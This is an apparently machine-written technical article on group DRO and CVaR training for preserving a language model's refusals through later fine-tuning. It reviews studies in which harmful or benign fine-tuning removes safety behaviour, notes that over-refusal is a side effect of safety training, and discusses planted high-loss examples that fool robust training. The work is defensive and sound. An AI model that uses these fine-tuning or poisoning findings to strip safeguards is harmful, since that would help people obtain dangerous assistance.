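# Worst-group training objectives for keeping a language model's safety behaviour through later fine-tuning

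## Safety training, later fine-tuning and the case for protecting the worst group

A worst-group training objective scores a model on the subset of the data where it does worst, whereas ordinary training scores it on the average. Researchers developed these objectives for image and text classifiers that did well overall but badly on a minority of cases, and some now apply them to the safety of large language models. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and the developer or a customer later fine-tunes it for another purpose, the model loses some of its refusal behaviour. Safety retention is how much of that behaviour remains. If the model mainly stops refusing a few kinds of request, strengthening its refusals of those kinds beforehand might preserve more than further improving the average would.

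### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing, and the resulting base model has little reason to turn a harmful request down. Refusal comes from the training that follows, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning: people or other models write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. For safety, the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights θ so as to lower the loss on each pair of a prompt x and a target answer y of n tokens,

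$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is near zero when the model gives the whole refusal a probability near one. Developers mix these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers, and they need few of them. A share of about 5% is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues.

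In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses these comparisons to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. A developer can also use them to train a separate reward model, which scores any answer, as NVIDIA did for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). For harmful prompts, the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer was a refusal, because a model trained only on the harmful-prompt comparisons may start refusing harmless requests too (over-refusal).

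In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however useful it is, and a curt refusal gets a low reward even though it is safe. OpenAI used this reward for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned either to comply in full or to refuse outright. Each safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written rules.

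A developer's own later training can make a model less safe before any customer fine-tunes it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsafe answers at successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. For the ordinary chat version, the share on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then ended at 3.9%. On a second collection, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then ended at 9.8%. Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down to its level after supervised fine-tuning.

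### Fine-tuning for another purpose

Downstream fine-tuning is any training that follows safety training and serves another purpose. For example, a company might supply sample answers to train a model to sort its support tickets or write in its house style. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning starts from the safety-trained weights and lowers the same loss ℓ as before, now over the customer's examples. That loss has no term that rewards the model for keeping its refusals.

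OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, new organisations lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

The customer's data may contain harmful examples, either intentionally or by oversight. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write *p* for the harmful share in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Training is harmful fine-tuning when *p* is above zero and benign fine-tuning when *p* = 0. Studies in this area usually report accuracy on the customer's task and a harmful score, which is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model classes as harmful.

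Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave them 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories prohibited by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that received a 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. (The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the system prompts did.) Dolly, another public benign dataset, produced smaller rises, to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

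Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, all on benign data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the versions came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the seven models of the main experiment, all 21 LoRA runs on Alpaca produced such a rise. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a request for bank-robbery instructions with a plan, but it still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Such narrow tasks mostly left refusal intact. The one exception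 was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to the much larger commercial systems.

The reason fine-tuning removes refusal so easily is less clear. One possible reason is that refusals tend to be short and alike. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions opened with the same four words. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal within roughly 100 training steps, about as fast as it learned an arbitrary fixed sentence. They argue that such a refusal is easy to overwrite because it depends so little on the content of the request. Answers that explained the harm in each request lasted somewhat better, though not well. In one Mistral-7B model trained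 on such answers, the rate of harmful answers still rose from 10.5% to 70.1% after further fine-tuning.

This loss of safety behaviour is usually called "forgetting", though a model can still recognise harmful requests after it stops refusing them. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Applied unchanged at the last token of the request, the classifier worked about as well on every fine-tuned version, including versions that complied with most harmful requests. Those versions still encoded that a request was harmful but no longer acted on it. In what follows, a model has forgotten a safety example if it used to answer it safely and no longer does, whatever its activations still contain.

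### Three points of intervention

Huang and colleagues sort most defences by when they act. Some change the alignment stage, when the developer trains the model on safety examples, so that later training does less damage. Others change the fine-tuning job itself. Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version of the second approach, mixing between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was between 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples. This was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 250.

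The remaining option is to repair or withhold the model after fine-tuning. Latif and colleagues lowered the unsafe rate of a small reasoning model with only 30 training prompts while preserving most of its mathematical ability. OpenAI checks each customer's fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, sets a pass threshold for each, and blocks deployment if the model fails any of them. OpenAI therefore uses a worst-group criterion in practice, but as a test rather than a training objective.

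Repeating all of safety training after every customer's job is expensive, as Huang and colleagues point out, and it may spoil the performance for which the customer fine-tuned the model. Work at the alignment stage happens once and covers every later use. When the weights are public, it is also all that the developer can count on, because other people control the training after release. But the developer must prepare the model for data that nobody has yet seen. A defence at a single stage also may not be enough. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from different phases and found that a defence built for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another.

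### Average loss and worst-group loss

Whatever the stage, training needs a single number to push down. The standard choice is the mean loss over all n training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and average-loss training is the plainer term:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Now divide the examples into groups. A group is a subset that the developer judges separately, such as one category of harmful request. (The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO uses the word for the set of sampled answers to one prompt, which is a different thing.) If group g has n_g examples and mean loss L_g, the worst-group loss is the largest of the group means:

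$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{while} \qquad L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta).$$

The average loss weights each group by its size, so a model can do very badly on a small group without raising the average much. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts and counts each unsafe answer as a loss of 1 and each safe answer as 0. The mean loss then equals the failure rate.

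| Prompts | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| One rare kind | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.9% | 49 |

With an average failure rate of 4.9%, the model refuses about 19 harmful requests in 20 on average, but most of its failures come from the 5% of prompts that ask for the rare kind of harm, where it fails 60% of the time. Average-loss training may make this worse. If a change lowers the failure rate on the common kinds to 1% and raises it on the rare kind to 78%, the average improves slightly, to 4.85%. Under the worst-group loss, the same change is a deterioration, from 60% to 78%.

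Real classifiers show gaps of this size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, with one group for each combination of hair colour and gender. Its accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

Whether the worst-group loss reveals a weakness depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose the 50 fragile prompts in the example were spread evenly across ten categories of 100 prompts each, instead of forming their own category. Each category would then contain five of them and have a failure rate of 4.9%, so the worst-group loss would also be 4.9% and the weakness would be as hidden as before.

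### The argument in four premises

Qi and colleagues noticed that benign fine-tuning weakened some of their 11 categories more than others, and suggested that developers harden the weaker ones during alignment. Two years later Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, turned that suggestion into a training method built on group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst-group loss over groups defined beforehand. The case for training of this kind rests on four premises:

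1. Forgetting is uneven: downstream fine-tuning removes more of the safety behaviour in some groups than in others.
2. The developer can identify the weak groups before seeing the downstream data.
3. Worst-group training at the alignment stage strengthens those groups.
4. The gain survives later training and extends to prompts that the model has never seen, at an acceptable cost.

The case for protecting the worst group depends on later fine-tuning eroding some safety behaviour more than the rest, and on the developer being able to predict which. If forgetting were even, a developer might as well improve the average. Forgetting can also be uneven without being predictable. The group with the highest loss at the end of safety training may not be the one that later loses the most, because a model may refuse two kinds of request equally well at release and later stop refusing only one of them.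 Chen and colleagues therefore look for the weak examples by simulating a customer's fine-tuning rather than relying on the loss.

Putting extra weight on a known weak group may not help. The model might memorise the few examples it has and refuse those, while still answering other requests of the same kind. Even if the group starts with a lower failure rate, a few hundred steps of someone else's training could bring it to the same rate it would have reached without the extra weight. A model can also retain every refusal by refusing everything, so any gain in the weak group has to be weighed against over-refusal and against any performance the customer loses on the task they fine-tuned the model for.

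## Minimising the loss of the worst known group

Group DRO turns the worst-group loss into the quantity that training lowers. Sagawa and colleagues look for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

where L_g is the mean loss of group g, as before. The approach belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a family of methods for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are themselves uncertain. The decision-maker lists the probability distributions that might be true and picks the option with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand.

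In group DRO the list contains every possible mixture of the groups. A mixture gives each group a share q_g, with the shares adding up to 1, and the model's mean loss under that mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has the whole share. Therefore

$$\max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

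The model in the earlier example fails on 2% of common requests and 60% of a rare kind, so its overall failure rate is at most 60% for any mix of the two. If training brings both rates below 10%, the overall rate will be below 10% for any mix.

This guarantee covers changes in how often each kind of request turns up, but not new kinds of request or new wordings that make an existing kind harder. It also holds only for a fixed θ. Downstream fine-tuning changes θ, so the mixture argument does not establish any protection against it.

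### The training algorithm

Computing every group's loss exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset at each step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and update the weights alongside the model. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η_q is a step size.
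3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, which can update the weights of several groups at once. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η_q is 0.5. Multiplying the weights by e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 gives 0.55 and 0.82, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses never changed, ten such steps would put about 98% of the weight on the second group. Normally, though, the second group's loss falls as it gains weight, because its examples move the parameters further. This continues until the groups that still carry weight have about the same loss.

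*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier algorithm that switched immediately to the groups with the highest average loss so far. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and replaced the sudden switches with the gradual update above. Their version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

They also proved that it converges when the loss is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Let ε_T be the gap, after T steps, between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the best achievable worst-group loss. With m groups,

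$$\text{expected } \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\left(R^2 G^2 + M^2 \ln m\right)},$$

where R, G and M are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of T, a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as many steps. The number of groups matters too: for a given error, the bound on the number of examples grows with m² log m. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, blame the noisy gradients that come from picking groups uniformly, and give algorithms that need only about m log m. Going from 10 categories of harmful request to 100 would multiply the first bound by 200 and the second by 20.

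None of this strictly applies to a language model, because its loss is far from convex. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) reports that most guarantees for DRO still cover only convex problems, and it contributes an algorithm with a guarantee for a single neuron. The evidence for using group DRO on large networks is experimental.

### Three standard datasets

Most of those experiments use the same few datasets. In each, a misleading cue predicts the right answer for most training examples and the wrong one for a minority. Each combination of answer and cue is a group.

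| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Is the bird a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Is the celebrity's hair blond or dark? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | A negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with a negation word where the second sentence follows |

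Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, but in the test images each type appears equally often on land and on water. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. The cue in MultiNLI, the presence of a negation word, is weaker. About 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, but only 7% of pairs contain one.

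### Could fixed weights do the same job?

A simpler remedy is to give examples from small groups a larger, fixed weight. Each example is usually weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which amounts to drawing from every group equally often. But some groups are harder to learn than others, so weighting the groups equally does not guarantee equal losses.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, any group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. Finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and inverse group size is only a guess at them.

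For non-convex losses, there may be no fixed group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points, and a choice between three models illustrates why. Model A has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, model B has the reverse, and model C has 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks C because its worst loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for A and B. But no fixed weights select C, because its weighted average is always 0.6, while whichever of A or B does well on the more heavily weighted point averages 0.5 or less.

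This probably doesn't matter much in practice. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) showed that a solution like C can be a local maximum of the weighted average, and that the usual algorithms, which follow weighted gradients, fail to find it when it is. But they expect such cases to be rare in large networks, and see no substantial difference between running one of these algorithms and training on a well-chosen mixture. If they are right, group DRO's practical advantage is that it finds good weights during training.

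Sagawa and colleagues compared the three approaches, using an image network (ResNet50) for the photographs and a small language model (BERT) for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Fixed upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
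| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The CelebA figure for average-loss training is higher than the 41.1% given earlier because the search for this comparison covered more settings. On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than no weighting, apparently because it gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It also lost much of its advantage without strong regularisation or early stopping.

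Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. Average-loss training now reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, so much of its earlier deficit came from poor settings. They also tried discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. This left only 224 images for Waterbirds, but the models trained on them scored 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO. On CelebA, discarding examples gave 85.6%, against 86.9% for group DRO. Both differences are within the error bars.

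MultiNLI was again the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and 69.6% for the better of two balancing methods. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when the misleading cue affects so little of the data. Cutting every group down to 1,521 pairs discards about 96% of MultiNLI, and most of the discarded data is useful for learning the task. Group DRO can keep all the data and adjust the weights only as much as the losses require. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results. A developer with a few heavily imbalanced groups might do as well by balancing them as by using group DRO, and balancing is faster.

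### What the method needs

Group DRO requires someone to name the groups beforehand and label every training example with its group, though the model does not need the labels once it is in use. Hill and colleagues point out that some other methods need group labels only for a smaller held-out set, which those methods use to retrain the network's last layer.

Minimising worst-group loss can still help when the group labels are imperfect. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person was smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training under the same regularisation. The substitute worked because wearing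 lipstick is closely correlated with gender, and groups unrelated to the real weakness would not have helped.

Labels matter even more for choosing between trained models. Idrissi and colleagues normally chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 points for average-loss training across these three datasets and a fourth. A developer who cannot measure accuracy on the weak group may therefore lose most of the benefit of training for it.

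### When the worst group cannot improve

The method also assumes that the groups can reach similar losses, but some cannot because their labels are noisy or the right answer is hard to predict. Suppose one category of safety examples has a loss of 0.6 that more training could bring down to 0.1, while another is stuck at 1.0, the lowest the model can reach. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, the stuck category holds about 98% of the weight after 20 steps, so the category that could still improve has little effect on training. Its loss could even rise from 0.6 to 1.0 without changing the worst-group loss.

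Language models are prone to this problem. The loss ℓ is a sum over the tokens of the target answer, so long answers tend to have higher losses than short ones. Averaging over tokens would correct for length, but varied answers would still be harder to predict than a stock refusal. When Oren and colleagues trained a language model to minimise its loss on the worst topics, the training concentrated almost entirely on difficult ones, such as long news stories. They corrected for this by estimating how unpredictable each topic is with a simple model of word pairs, then subtracting that estimate from the loss.

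The general form of this remedy replaces each group's loss with its excess loss, also called regret:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left( L_g(\theta) - L_g^{*} \right),$$

where L_g* is the lowest loss that the same kind of model could achieve on group g alone. In the example above, the excess losses are 0.5 and 0, so the weight moves to the category that can improve. The protection against mixtures survives the change, at least for the regression problems in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025).

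*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which the two objectives lead to different choices. The task is to estimate the means of two groups with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Every value in the first group is 0.1. Values in the second group are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no guess can bring its loss below 0.25.

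| Guess | Loss, first group | Loss, coin group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

They measure excess loss against the better of the two guesses. Group DRO picks 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 on the group that was easy to get right. Minimising the worst excess loss can also lead to a bad choice. In another of their examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second is clearly the better compromise, and group DRO selects it. Minimising the worst excess loss selects the first, because a third model has no loss on the first group, which makes the tiny difference between the two models on that group decisive.

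Excess loss has worked at scale in pretraining. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small reference model on 22 kinds of text, then trained a second small model with group DRO on its excess loss over the first. They kept only the average group weights from the second run and used them to mix the data for a model with 8 billion parameters, about 30 times larger than the small ones. That model reached the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps, and predicted all 22 kinds of text better, including those whose share had shrunk. This supports Słowik and Bottou's view that a good fixed mixture can be enough. The weights were not unique, however, since training a larger second model gave more weight to a different collection of web text.

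L_g* is hard to estimate. Słowik and Bottou advise first training a separate model on each group. If even that model performs unacceptably, they see no point in using DRO and recommend looking for better data or a better model. But a model trained on a small group gives a poor estimate. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) tested excess loss on medical data in which groups of patients had undergone different tests. Using excess loss helped when the groups' lowest achievable losses differed and the estimates were reliable. It did not help with four small hospitals that shared no measurements. For one of them, with 123 patients, the allowance for uncertainty lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so the loss for that hospital appeared to have far more room to fall than it probably did.

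## Covering groups that nobody has named

Group DRO does not protect a group missing from the developer's list, and can even leave that group worse off than average-loss training would. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that, however the data are divided, there is at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either average-loss training already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, so group DRO adds nothing, or some solution of group DRO has a higher loss on the omitted group than average-loss training would.

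Suppose model A has losses of 0.5 and 0.3 on two named categories of request and 0.2 on an equally large category that nobody named. Model B has losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Average-loss training would select A. Group DRO would select B, because B's worst named loss is 0.4 and A's is 0.5, even though B does much worse on the unnamed category. The same could easily happen with refusals if a developer sorts requests by type of harm, but the requests whose refusals are fragile share something else, such as a role-play framing or a rare language.

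The alternative is to protect every subset above a certain size, whatever its members have in common.

### The mean of the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the α fraction of examples with the highest loss. Its formal definition has the same shape as the group DRO objective, except that the weights now belong to single examples. With n examples and losses ℓ_1 to ℓ_n,

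$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The cap stops the weight from concentrating on one example. If αn is a whole number, giving the αn worst examples the full permitted weight and the rest none achieves the maximum. At α = 1 the objective is the ordinary average. The measure comes from finance and belongs to a class of risk measures that, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, are all worst-case averages over some set of distributions.

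CVaR limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, and the proof is short. Let group g have n_g ≥ αn examples. Give each of them a weight of 1/n_g and every other example a weight of zero. These weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn), so the definition permits them. Their weighted loss is the group's mean loss L_g. Since CVaR is the maximum over all permitted weights,

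$$L_g(\theta) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The proof doesn't depend on which examples belong to g, so the bound holds for all such groups at once, even if they overlap or cut across every category the developer can think of. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the same result for the underlying population in *DORO* and point out that the developer needs to supply only α, the share of the smallest group. The bound weakens gradually for smaller groups. If losses are never negative, a group with a share γ below α has a mean loss of at most α/γ times the CVaR.

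Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts form a hidden fragile group with a loss of 1.2 each, and the other 950 have a loss of 0.1 each. The average loss is 0.155, and only 5% of its weight is on the fragile group. CVaR at 5% is 1.2, and all its weight is on the fragile group. This would still hold if the 50 prompts were spread over ten categories, where the worst-group loss would not reveal them.

### Fairness without demographics

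Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied online services that do not know which group each user belongs to. A speech recogniser that often fails on a minority accent drives away the people who have it. The next version then trains on less of their speech and fails on it more often. To prevent this, they minimise a relative of CVaR that limits the weights collectively:

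$$\max_{w} \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (n w_i - 1)^2 \le \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2,$$

with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The left side of the constraint is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the weights are from uniform. The permitted weights form a "ball" around the training distribution.

For α up to one half, the chi-square ball contains every set of weights that CVaR permits, because CVaR keeps each n w_i between 0 and 1/α, so no squared term exceeds the limit. The chi-square objective is therefore at least as large as CVaR. It bounds the loss of the same groups, but never more tightly than CVaR does.

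The chi-squared divergence has an advantage in training. Its worst-case weights are zero for examples with a loss below some threshold η and grow in proportion to ℓ_i − η above it, whereas CVaR weights the whole tail equally. A developer can fix η in advance and easily minimise the mean of the squared excess with ordinary training software. Hashimoto and colleagues also found that it worked better than other divergences they tried.

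They tested the objective on a text-completion system trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English, without giving it the dialect labels. Crowd workers retyped tweets with the system's help. In simulations based on the workers' answers, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Results for the majority fell slightly.

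The bound is tightest when members of a group have similar losses. It can be very loose when a group with low average loss contains a few high-loss cases, because those cases can make up the whole tail.

### When the worst examples are mistakes

Suppose that 50 of the 950 easy prompts in the 1,000-prompt example have the wrong target answer, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. The model gives these answers a low probability, so each has a loss of 3.0.

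| Prompts | Number | Loss | Weight in the average | Weight in CVaR at 5% | Weight in CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 50 | 3.0 | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| Fragile | 50 | 1.2 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Others | 900 | 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Value of the objective | | | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

CVaR at 5% now selects only the mislabelled prompts. Training on it would put all the weight on teaching the model wrong answers and none on the fragile group, which gets some weight under average-loss training. The bound still holds, since the fragile group's loss of 1.2 is below the CVaR of 3.0, but that loss could more than double without changing the objective. The chi-square objective fails in the same way, because the 50 mislabelled prompts have the highest loss and the ball allows all the weight to go to them.

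Raising α to 10% gives the fragile group half the weight, but the developer would have to know that about 5% of the labels were wrong. This difficulty is inherent in optimising for the worst case. Methods in robust statistics are usually designed to limit the influence of outliers, and Kuhn and colleagues note that many of the field's estimators come from optimising for the best distribution in a set instead of the worst.

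Hashimoto and colleagues had warned that an attacker could create high-loss examples that resemble a minority. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA with two methods that try to find neglected groups without labels. The methods picked out 98% to 100% of the planted images and 93% to 97% of the smallest genuine group. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a rule based on the loss alone cannot tell planted examples from a genuine minority.

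Preference data for language models has the same weakness. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of DPO that minimises the worst-case loss over such a ball, which puts the weight on the comparisons the model gets most wrong. One limitation is that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

### Can robust training return the ordinary classifier?

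Protecting every subset may make no difference, even with perfect labels. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) examined classifiers trained over divergence balls, such as the chi-square ball, and proved three results, each under different assumptions.

The simplest concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It places no restriction on the type of classifier. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has already reached its maximum of 1. A similar result for CVaR shows why. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove that if a model always gives the same answer to the same input,

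$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{average error}}{\alpha}\right),$$

because errors fill the tail before any right answer enters it. The earlier model with an average failure rate of 4.9% has a CVaR at 5% of 98%. The change that lowered its average to 4.85%, at the expense of the rare kind of request, also lowers CVaR, to 97%. By this measure, too, the model has improved.

The formula applies when a language model gives one answer per prompt and a moderation model marks each answer as safe or harmful. Comparing versions of the model by the CVaR of those marks cannot favour one with a higher harmful score. The formula fails when the developer samples many answers to each prompt and uses them to estimate that prompt's failure probability. One model might always fail on a tenth of the prompts, and another might fail a fifth of the time on half of them. Both have an average failure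 rate of 10%, but CVaR at 10% is 100% for the first and 20% for the second.

Training uses a smooth loss instead of the 0–1 loss, and here Hu and colleagues need much stronger assumptions:

- The model can represent any (measurable) function.
- Training uses the true distribution of the data, not a finite sample.
- The function that defines the divergence is differentiable.
- The loss is classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average gives the classifier with the lowest possible error.
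- The loss treats all classes alike or, with two classes, depends only on the product of the correct label (+1 or −1) and the model's score.

Under these assumptions, at least one solution to the robust problem makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. Every solution makes these predictions on the inputs that have nonzero weight in the worst case.

The token loss ℓ satisfies the conditions on the loss if each complete answer counts as a class. The conditions on the model and the data do not hold for a real network and a finite set of safety examples. Even if they did, the theorem would cover only the most probable answer. It would treat a model that refuses a request with probability 0.6 and one that refuses it with probability 0.95 as making the same prediction, although the first would fail to refuse in 40% of sampled answers and the second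 in 5%.

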